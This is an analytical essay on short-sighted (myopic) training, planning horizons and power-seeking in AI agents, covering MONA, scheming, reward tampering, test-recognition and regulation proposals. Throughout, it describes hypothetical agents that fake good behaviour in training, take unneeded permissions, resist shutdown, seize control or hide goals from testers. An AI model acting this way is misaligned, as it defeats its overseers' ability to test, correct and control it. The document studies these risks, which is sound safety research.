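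Developers could test MONA's effect on power-seeking with the previous section's example of an optional detour for extra permissions. They would train one agent on the final result and another with MONA, and tell the overseer to approve the detour only when the task required it. If the MONA agent still took unnecessary permissions, either the overseer had approved them by mistake or the agent had learned to value something beyond its next reward. The second possibility is more worrying because MONA controls which actions are rewarded in training but only indirectly affects what the agent comes to want.

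## Checking whether short-sighted training has produced a short-sighted agent

By definition, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0 never gives up reward now for a later gain, but a neural network trained at γ = 0 might. Training adjusts the network until it earns high immediate reward on its training tasks, and a network with a far-sighted goal might earn that reward just as well as one with a short-sighted goal. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, therefore distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself cares only about the present. They think myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't ensure it, and they admit that nobody has a precise account of myopic cognition.

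Xu and Hubinger's test case is a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 when pressed but lowers its reward in the next episode by 10. Pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, where γ is the discount factor per episode, so an optimal agent presses only if γ is below 0.1. Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press. An agent that doesn't press gives up reward now for more later, as does an agent that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards.

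Short-sighted training can fail to produce a short-sighted agent in at least four ways.

| What goes wrong | What a tester might see |
|---|---|
| Overseers approve far-sighted plans, and the agent adopts the plans' goals | The agent gives up some approval to secure the long-term result |
| The agent keeps a long-term goal from another part of training | It gives up current reward for a later benefit that nobody rewarded |
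| Developers or algorithms select among agents by later results | Far-sighted behaviour appears when the selection is on and disappears when it is off |
| The agent builds, or turns into, a far-sighted one | Early tests look fine, but its programs or its later sessions plan ahead |

### Approval that teaches a long-term goal

An agent trained with MONA can earn approval by predicting what the overseer will like, or by wanting the same long-term result as the overseer. Training rewards both equally as long as they lead to the same actions.

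The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power. Suppose a developer wants a system that maximizes a company's profit over the next year. Scoring each attempt after a full year would take too long, so the developer rewards actions that look likely to raise profit. If the developer judges those actions well enough, an agent that simply wants long-term profit may earn as much reward as any other, partly because it spends no effort thinking about its supervisor.

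Carlsmith also points out that training an agent on forecasts gives only coarse control over its goal. A supervisor may see that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years but not whether it will harm outsiders along the way. A reward based on what actually happened could distinguish plans that cause such harm from plans that don't. Training on forecasts might therefore give the agent a long-term goal that differs from the intended one in ways the supervisor can't detect.

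### Goals that reach past the episode

Carlsmith uses the term "beyond-episode goal" for any goal concerned with what happens after the episode. Here, an episode is the period over which training can penalise an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to the end of June, that period can't exceed six months, because no update to the network can depend on anything that happens after June. An episode in this sense may differ from what developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation.

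In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time. Both goals earn the same reward unless training offers a choice between coins now and coins after the ten minutes end. Human evolution is a rough precedent. It has run for a few billion years, so it can't have selected for concern about the next trillion years, yet some people care about them.

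The main argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training never directly encourages them, and penalises them whenever they reduce reward within the episode, unless the agent understands this and hides them. This holds whether an episode lasts five minutes or a month. Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because the agent gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, but describes part of this view as a hazy intuition.

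The problem also arises inside an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) compares an agent that cares about the reward for the whole episode with one that cares only about the return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, as is common for language models, every action has the same return, so the two agents behave identically throughout training. MONA gives different actions different returns, which favours the second kind of agent, but Redwood notes that it could also produce a mix of other motives.

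Short-sighted training may also be only one of several training stages. If developers first reward a model for finishing whole projects and then apply MONA, the MONA stage can remove far-sighted behaviour that lowers immediate reward, but it has no direct way to remove a far-sighted goal that does not lower that reward in the situations covered by the training.

### Selection that looks further ahead than the learner

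*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the main experiment on this question. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by driving away those who are hard to predict. A learner that ignores the future should have no reason to drive users away. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so hidden, and they looked for changes to training that would reveal it.

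In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next reward by 1, so an optimal agent cooperates only if γ is above 1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent should learn to defect. An agent that cooperates more often than it defects fails the test.

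Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always passed. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (one algorithm tuning another) that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards were unchanged and each agent still learned at γ = 0, but the selection favoured cooperators. Failures were more common in larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 agents) and with more frequent selection.

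Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training may produce cooperation partly because of when it compares agents. If selection happens every few steps, an agent that cooperated earlier may have a higher reward by the time of the comparison. To check this, they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximized total reward over the last T steps. This algorithm produced cooperation only when T was more than 1.

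But population-based training produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step. The proposed explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in a better position than an agent that defects. Selection therefore favors cooperators without taking future rewards into account.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. In this test the agent couldn't observe its previous action, so its estimates averaged over both rows of the table. The agent mostly receives −1/2 while it keeps defecting and 0 while it keeps cooperating. If a cooperating agent starts defecting, it receives 1/2 once and −1/2 after that, so its estimate for defecting falls and it may go back to cooperating.

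In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning at γ = 0 ended up cooperating most of the time. The effect persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. However, the researchers began each run by giving the agent one false memory of a bad result from defecting and starting it as though it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect.

They also tested context swapping, a remedy that moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that cooperating benefits the next agent in that copy instead of the one that cooperated. All the Q-learning agents passed with context swapping, and failures under population-based training fell to near the ordinary level in most settings. But with 10 agents and selection at every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

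The remedy didn't work in a simulated news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones caused less change with population-based training than without it, so a test on a weak system could miss the problem.

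These experiments used tiny systems. The agent in the policy-gradient test had a single adjustable number, and the researchers built the news service so that recommendations would change its users. The experiments show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but not how often large models would fail. Carlsmith notes that outer selection may exert much weaker pressure than training updates, but developers do select among models. If a company trains twenty chatbots on immediate ratings and keeps the one whose users return most often the next month, it is selecting for results a month later.

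### A far-sighted successor

A short-sighted agent can still create something far-sighted. Suppose it earns immediate approval for writing a program to run a warehouse for a year. The best program may be one that plans a year ahead, and the agent can write it without caring about the coming year. Xu and Hubinger therefore require that a safely myopic agent never build a successor that lacks its restrictions, or remove those restrictions from itself. Testing only the original agent would miss this failure, so a tester would also have to examine what it builds.

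The agent's own goals may also change. Redwood argues that if an agent has mostly short-term goals and a slight long-term one, it could settle on the long-term goal when it reflects on what it wants. The agent has reason to preserve a long-term goal for the future, but little reason to preserve a goal such as getting immediate reward.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, because shared memory or continued training could spread it to other copies. A goal with a one-in-a-million chance of arising in each session would have a 63% chance of arising at least once across a million independent sessions. Nobody knows the real chance, but a test of a few thousand fresh sessions would probably miss a goal that rare.

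### Is myopia worth having?

Evan Hubinger and others have defended myopia mainly as a protection against deception. An agent that never gives up a present gain for a later one has no reason to behave well in training so that it can misbehave once deployed. Hubinger has been especially interested in agents that imitate a person one step at a time. He and Xu explain that such an agent wouldn't give someone an oversimplified plan just to make that person's next actions easier to imitate.

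In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training brings no major benefit to justify the burden it puts on overseers. He also doubted that such training would make the overseer's feedback safer. If an overseer approves whatever seems likely to produce the most berries, and gaining control of the farm would produce more, the agent learns to gain control of the farm.

Part of the dispute concerned a mathematical equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Now define a reward

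r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × the highest approval available in s′

A far-sighted agent that maximizes the discounted sum of r makes the same choices as a myopic agent that maximizes M, because the second term cancels whatever the agent could gain from the next state. In the earlier coding-agent example, reading the log had an approval of 0.7 and taking administrator access had an approval of 0.3. The best second steps after them were worth 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. At γ = 1, the new rewards for the first step are 0.2 and −0.7. Adding the second step brings the totals back to 0.7 and 0.3, so the far-sighted agent also reads the log.

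Ngo's opponents accepted the equivalence but didn't think it made the two methods equally safe in practice. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that people make less dangerous mistakes when they judge actions than when they write reward functions. In one case, a program trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each move would have objected to the circling. Shah also hoped that overseers with AI assistance could remain more capable than the agents they train.

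Ngo replied that tasks where we want new strategies are different, because the overseer has to judge an unfamiliar action by its likely results. Turner thought this still left an obstacle to power-seeking, since many separate approval judgements would have to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo didn't consider the judgements separate, because the overseer applies the same test to each one.

Imitation avoids this problem because the overseer compares the agent's action with what a person would do and never scores the action's results. But an agent may need to learn to plan ahead in order to imitate someone who does. Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training isn't particularly likely to lead to myopic cognition, but defended such training on other grounds.

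Even an agent with real myopic cognition might not act myopically. Xu and Hubinger consider an agent that cares only about its own episode but knows that its earlier selves reasoned just as it does. If all of them press the button, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none do, each gets 0. The agent may conclude that if it holds back, its predecessor probably did too. In another version, pressing subtracts 10 from the reward of every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on would hold back if it thought it had more than a 10% chance of being past step 1,000.

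These cases mean that a tester can't conclude that an agent cares about the future just because it holds back. They may be relevant to current systems, because a language model can be unsure whether it is in training or in use, and Xu and Hubinger think this uncertainty could lead a myopic agent to act deceptively.

### Does next-token prediction count as myopic?

Language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text, which sounds like a one-step task. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) distinguishes three meanings of "myopic", and whether a language model is myopic depends on which meaning is used.

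The first question is whether the model reasons about the future at all. Training can favor this, because predicting a strong player's next chess move involves working out the opponent's possible replies.

The second thing to check is whether training optimizes only the next prediction. It doesn't in a transformer, the standard design for language models, because later predictions reuse calculations made at earlier tokens, and training adjusts those calculations to help with both the next prediction and later ones. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts to retrieve where the tower is, even though the next word will almost certainly be "is". In informal experiments at the company Conjecture, researchers trained four models, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so that later predictions couldn't shape earlier calculations, and compared them with four normal ones. They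 reported that the loss in performance was minimal for the smallest model and grew with size, but published no figures.

The third is whether the model chooses its output because of the effects it will have. Pretraining on human text is myopic in this sense, since the text already exists and no prediction can change what comes next. In a comment on the piece, Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a model that must predict the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and then the 11th, 89. It could make the second task easier by answering 55.0000000000034, whose last digits store the 9th number, 34. Training wouldn't favour this, because the model sees the true number, not its own answer, before making its second prediction. The extra digits would only make its first prediction less accurate.

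The third meaning matters most for power-seeking. A pure predictor gains nothing by making the world easier to predict, although it can still write the words of a character who wants power. This protection weakens when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, and it no longer applies when they use reinforcement learning to train a model on the results of its own actions, as they do with agents.

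More recent work uses "myopic" to mean a lack of ability. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces small tasks that require planning a creative leap in advance, such as finding new connections in a network of facts. Models trained to predict the next token produced less varied and original answers than models trained to predict several tokens together. In a 2026 talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan concludes that standard next-token training is "fundamentally myopic". But a model that plans badly can still have a long-term goal, so these results are little evidence of what a model would give up for later reward. They also complicate testing, since an agent may fail to make a far-sighted sacrifice only because it didn't see the opportunity.

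### What a tester could measure now

The training process is the easiest thing to test. Developers could put Krueger's dilemma through their full set-up, including any step where they compare models and keep the best. They could also vary the rewards to estimate how far ahead the resulting agents look. If cooperating gives up a reward of c now and brings b after d steps, an optimal agent cooperates only when γ^d is above c/b. For example, if cooperating gives up 1 now and brings 2 ten steps later, an optimal agent cooperates only when γ is above about 0.93.

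Such tests need many repeats. If a method fails in a third of runs, as Q-learning did, five runs would all pass 13% of the time, and ten would all pass about 2% of the time. Thirty passes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The results would be evidence about the training method in a toy setting, not about a particular model with goals from earlier training.

Testing a finished model is harder because the tester has to know what it values. The equivalence between approval and reward means that the same actions can be optimal for a myopic agent with one goal and a far-sighted agent with another. Describing the dilemma in a prompt wouldn't show whether a language model is short-sighted, since it may cooperate because people in its training text do. Training the model further on the dilemma at γ = 0 would give it real payoffs. If it kept cooperating after it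 had clearly learned them, that would be a serious warning that it isn't short-sighted.

Redwood describes another approach, the honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own reward in a sealed environment and tell it that accepting may stop them from deploying it. A model that wants only reward in the current episode should accept, while one that wants influence later should decline so as not to risk its deployment. Declining is ambiguous, though, because a well-behaved model would also decline. The model may also doubt that the offer is genuine, and Redwood warns that training on the results could make it more doubtful.

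Passing any of these tests is weak evidence that a model is short-sighted if a far-sighted one would try to pass. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model has a beyond-episode goal. If a model with such a goal would pass half the time and a short-sighted one 95% of the time, a pass lowers our estimate to about 12%. If the far-sighted model usually recognises tests and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19%.

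Developers learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, provided they don't respond by training the model until it passes. Such training could remove the far-sighted goal or teach the model to hide it, and the same test can't distinguish the two. Developers would need other tests they had kept out of training, and Redwood thinks even those could lose their value if changes to training made the model better at avoiding notice in general.

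## Judging the claim that long-horizon optimization drives the risk

Developers can't yet measure how far ahead a model's goals reach, so the claim that long horizons make advanced AI dangerous rests mostly on argument. The argument has four premises:

1. Competition will lead developers to train AI systems on outcomes that come long after the actions that caused them.
2. This training will produce agents that pursue distant goals.
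3. For most distant goals, gaining control and avoiding shutdown is optimal.
4. Capable agents will act accordingly.

The power-seeking theorems support part of premise 3 and none of the other premises. They show that in many environments, under most rearrangements of its rewards, a sufficiently patient agent does best by avoiding shutdown and keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that, for γ close to 1, such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

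The horizon matters to premise 3 because it determines which kinds of power are worth having. Turner's 2019 post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the example of two roommates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. Choosing the shop gives more POWER when γ is close to 0, and choosing the home gives more when γ is close to 1.

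Even if all four premises are true, the long horizon might not be what makes these systems dangerous. It is the cause only if otherwise similar systems with short horizons are much safer.

### The case for restricting long-term planners

The best-known version of the argument is in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They single out the long-term planning agent, which they define as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. The main current example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

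They argue that if people may at some point withhold reward from a system that maximizes it, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the chance. Michael Cohen explained the underlying assumptions on the Center for AI Policy podcast in 2024. He assumes that the agent can form explanations of the world at least as well as people can, and that it gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. He also assumes that the agent considers it possible that tampering with the source of its reward would bring it high reward, and that trying this wouldn't require an extreme sacrifice. If a takeover is also possible, Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably carry one out and then keep using resources to make any interruption of its reward less likely.

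This argument concerns one goal, getting reward, so the doubts about counting rearrangements of reward functions don't affect it. But it depends on the horizon. Suppose a takeover lasts ten steps, during which the agent gets no reward, and then guarantees the maximum reward of 1 per step. If the agent's operators already give it 0.5 per step, taking over gives it more discounted reward only when γ is above about 0.93. If they give it 0.9 per step, γ has to be above about 0.99. A risk that the operators will later withhold reward lowers both thresholds.

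Cohen has proposed a design, Boxed Myopic AI, that removes this incentive. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent's effects on the outside world can't change that reward. Even if it can predict those effects, it has no incentive to cause them. Cohen thinks developers could build such a system, but it would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. The design doesn't rely on a short horizon alone, because the sealed room also limits what the agent can affect.

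For agents without such limits, Cohen and colleagues propose a ban: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". They also want governments to control the resources needed to build these agents and to make reporting mandatory. They don't think testing could replace the ban, because a capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until someone deploys it. Cohen warns that years of successful tests on agents that can't recognise them would be no evidence about agents that can. Cohen thinks some long-term planners might be harmless or even "magnificent", but nobody knows how to build one that would stay under human control if it were able to escape.

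The definition doesn't specify how long a horizon must be to count as "long". Cohen would write the definition into law and combine it with indirect measures of capability, such as a list of dangerous abilities and an estimate of the computing power needed to produce them. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt. A cutoff for γ wouldn't work, because developers could change the length of a step or train without discounting in episodes of any length. A cutoff in days or months would have to count linked sessions together. Because the definition depends on what developers designed the algorithm to do, it might miss a system that learned a distant goal from short-sighted training.

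Later statements put more weight on autonomy in general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents able to plan, act and pursue goals across almost all human tasks could lead to an irreversible loss of control, and traces the risk to current training methods. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked the US government to lead work on standards for measuring "long-horizon autonomy", which it listed among the capabilities that amplify other risks, separately from those that threaten the public directly.

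### Whether any law uses the horizon

*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) comes closest to basing regulation on the horizon. It proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators would allow T consecutive actions once they have learned from experience that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Regulators could count actions without knowing the agent's goals or observing everything it affects.

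A developer could get around such a limit by packing more into each action. Extending the limit gradually is also a weakness, because an agent with distant goals would have reason to behave well in short sequences so that regulators permit longer ones. Osogami recognises that an agent might act harmlessly until a chosen date.

The laws and proposals that Osogami reviews rely on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and none uses planning horizon as its trigger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later repealed, also centred on compute, as did the US bills that followed it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least half a billion dollars, and Cohen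 said it wasn't really about loss of control. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, does cover loss of control, but it also selects models by compute.

Compute is a poor indicator of how far ahead a system plans. Osogami adds that many agents now gain much of their ability from reasoning while they run, which training compute doesn't measure. The ban in *Science* has the same problem because, according to Osogami, compute is its only specific criterion for deciding which planners are too dangerous to build.

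### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Even a perfect definition of long-term planners would leave open whether they would try to take over. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the theorems provide, namely that many agents would pursue some value so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people, for example, want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world.

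Keeping options open doesn't have to lead to domination. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that resists shutdown may also just be protecting a plan it already has. Its resistance would make a takeover harder to stop, but wouldn't explain why the agent wanted to take over.

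A more patient agent will give up more to keep running, but whether it sends an email asking for another day or disables a data centre depends on what it values and which options it has.

Thorstad also objects to treating an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so. A person who meets an old lady could help her, rob her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values across these options would favour something other than helping, yet this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Thorstad notes good evidence that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. This is better evidence that they understand morality than that they are motivated by it, so defenders of the argument can accept it and still doubt that training will make agents care about morality. But they need a separate argument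 for that doubt, because the theorems don't address it.

In May 2023, Turner raised a different objection in a note added to Turner's own 2019 post. Turner called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and wrote that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Training uses reward to adjust a network, but it needn't make the network seek reward or find the policy that earns the most.

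Turner's objection weakens premise 2, which links training to an agent's goals, but doesn't affect the mathematics behind premise 3. If training needn't give a network its reward function as a goal, it needn't give it the training discount either. The learners that cooperated despite training at γ = 0 are a small-scale example. The objection also applies to the argument in *Science*, which depends on the assumption that advanced reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward very well. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, says on its profile page *Michael Cohen* that Cohen's conclusion holds "subject to several assumptions" and that most of his research is on finding designs that violate them.

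### What γ does when agents aren't optimal

Turner's note refers readers to later work that drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, relies on a weaker property called retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as which outcomes it rewards, changes which outcomes it brings about.

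Suppose B is a larger set of outcomes than A, and each setting that leads to A can be rearranged in n ways that each lead to B. If no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the player can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. Each setting that leads to death has two rearrangements that lead to a fruit, so at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. The result applies to optimal agents, agents that pick outcomes at random, and some agents that learn by trial and error.

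The theorem does not include γ, but how far ahead the rewarded outcomes lie has a similar effect. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent starts with a choice of five actions. Suppose it will die unless it moves down. If the settings assign rewards to the first action itself, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other actions as favour moving down, so most agents die. If they assign rewards to what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, the same counting argument predicts that most agents survive and leave the first room, because far more different screens are possible outside it.

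When an agent cares about both immediate and later rewards, their relative weight depends on γ. Suppose the first action gives a reward between 0 and 1, and survival brings an extra reward of 2 ten steps later. When γ is above about 0.93, moving down to survive is best whatever the immediate rewards are. At γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth only about 0.002 now, so the best action is almost always the one with the larger immediate reward.

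Turner and Tadepalli say that an agent retargetable only over its immediate actions is less concerning but less useful. Training with an overseer's approval complicates this, because an overseer who approves steps towards building a bridge could instead approve steps towards building a factory. The trained agent would then bring about a different distant result, even though training used γ = 0. Randomly rearranging the approval scores would mostly produce aimless behaviour, but changing the overseer's goal would not. Since power helps with many of the goals an overseer might have, the counting argument could apply to myopic training too.

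Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never got out of the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the reward could not lead it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later method, explores well enough to reach many different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli expect that, for most reward functions, sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that seek power in the real world.

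Thorstad replies that this conjecture goes well beyond what they proved. Retargetability also doesn't answer the objection that developers don't choose reward functions at random. The newer theorems do show that power-seeking tendencies don't depend on perfect optimization. They make it harder to dismiss premise 3 on the ground that real agents make mistakes, but we can't use them to predict which goals a particular developer's training will produce.

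### Whether useful systems need distant goals

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), dispute the first part of the argument, that competition will favour systems with distant goals. They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a game of chess, on its own merits. Planning a company's next decade is long-term, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it.

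Barak and Edelman accept that developers may build AI systems with long-term goals. But they argue that such systems could take control only if they were much more powerful than people assisted by short-term AI systems. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have a large advantage.

Their main reason is that the world becomes harder to predict further ahead. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and those who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above. If long-term leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they would expect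 leaders to score at the very top. However, in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with firm size, from about 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees. We also can't infer much from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

In comments on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, one reader argued that a superhuman system wouldn't need an elaborate strategy because it could use a short plan in an area where it was much better than people, such as breaking into computer networks. Once it was safe from interference, it could pursue its longer-term goals.

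Unpredictability can also make power more valuable. Suppose an agent will spend the rest of its time in one of two rooms, whose rewards per step are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If it must choose before it knows the rewards, it can expect 1/2 per step. If it can keep both options open until it learns the rewards, it can pick the better room and expect 2/3. The extra 1/6 per step adds up to about 17 units of discounted reward at γ = 0.99 and 1.7 at γ = 0.9. An agent that knew the rewards from the start would gain nothing by waiting. So even if nobody can predict the next decade, an agent that cares about it could have good reason to collect money, computers and allies.

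Barak and Edelman's other main reason is that they expected powerful systems to come from training on short-term objectives, since an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may rarely reach the reward. If each step carries a 10% chance of a fatal mistake, only about 0.5% of 50-step attempts succeed. This obstacle shrinks as models improve. With a 1% chance of a fatal mistake per step, about 61% of attempts succeed, and researchers now often train agents on the final results of tasks with many turns.

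But even a week-long coding project is short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because someone can judge the software when it is finished. Progress on such projects therefore doesn't refute their argument. Their suggestion that people could extract useful short-term components from a long-term system is weaker. Edelman later agreed with a critic that doing so would probably be extremely hard.

### What developers gain from a longer horizon

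Developers have strong reasons to want systems that can handle long tasks. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) predicted that language models would need to get better at long tasks before they could automate research, since many important research problems take many steps. In the newsletter *Import AI 453*, Jack Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test from METR and the research group Epoch in which AI models recreate complex existing software on their own. The models can do this for programs with thousands of lines of code.

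This requires ability, which an agent can have without distant goals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, likewise defines "long-horizon" as a property of the task.

Developers can also give agents longer tasks without rewarding later outcomes. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes systems that divide a long task into smaller goals and pass difficult parts to a stronger model. It reports that agents drift from their goal as tasks get longer and can lose track of earlier constraints when software shortens their records to save space. It attributes much of the failure to the systems that keep an agent running, not to the model. Where that is right, better memory and organisation could provide some of the benefits of long-horizon training.

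A chain of short tasks has to be very reliable, though. If each of 50 tasks succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the project, the chain succeeds 61% of the time. If checking each result raises the success rate per task to 99.9%, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. Training on the final outcome, by contrast, can teach an agent to recover from early mistakes and to do work now that makes later tasks easier.

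Overseeing each step slows the agent most when people have to do it while the agent works. Reviewing 1,000 actions for ten seconds each takes nearly three hours. The podcast's host, Jakub Kraus, expected businesses to avoid constraints like Cohen's sealed room unless someone outside required them. MONA fits commercial pressure more easily because it needs the overseer's approval only during training, and the agent can then run at full speed. But its published experiments were too small to show how much worse an agent trained with it would perform on a week-long project.

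Competition therefore gives developers a good reason to train on outcomes up to the end of a project. They have less reason to train on outcomes years away, because feedback would come so slowly. Selecting models by later results could still create some pressure to optimize for those outcomes. The larger danger depends more on premise 2, because an agent would have to learn goals that extend much further into the future than the projects it trained on.

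### Scope, knowledge and scale

Some of the danger that people attribute to long horizons may come from what an agent cares about. Thorstad describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent gives each region of the universe a weight and can use up resources in one region to improve another. The original model doesn't discount, but γ is easy to add. Suppose that using up some of the resources where people live costs the agent an amount h per step from now on, and brings it an amount g per step elsewhere, starting one step later. The exchange is worthwhile when

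γ > h/g

An agent that cares half as much about the region where people live as about the other region makes the exchange at any γ above 0.5, and one that doesn't care about the human region at all makes it at any γ above 0. An agent that cares about the human region at least as much as about the other never makes the exchange, however patient it is. Thorstad points out that designers would naturally give the human region a large weight, and that Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't explain why it would end up small. One possible reason, suggested by Turner's objection, is that a designer can choose a reward function but can't directly choose what the network comes to value.

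What an agent knows can also matter more than how patient it is. An agent with γ = 0.99 that earns a reward of 1 per step would give up as much as 99 to prevent a shutdown one step away. If it sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the shutdown will happen, it would give up only about 0.1. A much less patient agent, with γ = 0.5, would give up as much as 1 if it were certain of the shutdown. Training on long tasks may increase such knowledge, since an agent that works for days has more chances to learn who oversees it and how they might stop it. Longer tasks could then be more dangerous even if the agent cared no more about the distant future.

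A commenter on Barak's essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) says that an agent may turn against the people it works for when its goals differ even slightly from theirs and working against them would help it achieve those goals. The commenter says this happens less often with weak agents on short tasks, and expects it to happen more often with powerful agents that run for a long time. On this view, longer tasks are dangerous partly because they give an agent more situations in which opposing people would help it.

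Having many agents can also partly substitute for a long horizon. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent share one goal and have γ = 0.5. If one copy gives up 1 now so that every copy gains 0.01 at the next step, the total gain is 10, which is worth 5 now, so the sacrifice serves the shared goal. A single agent would refuse because its own gain would be worth only 0.005 now. Many short-sighted copies could therefore make sacrifices for power that none of them would make alone, but only if each copy cared about what the others gained.

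Barak's essay now lists loss of control among the ways AI could lead to very bad outcomes, and Barak has named two developments that would change the present situation. One is evidence that a model has persistent long-term goals of its own that stay the same in every role, including when one copy monitors another. The other is deploying a model as a single entity that talks to everyone and remembers everything, instead of as many agents that each see only part of the information. Barak wants developers to look for such goals in training and in use, and thinks deploying a model as a single entity would be a bad idea.
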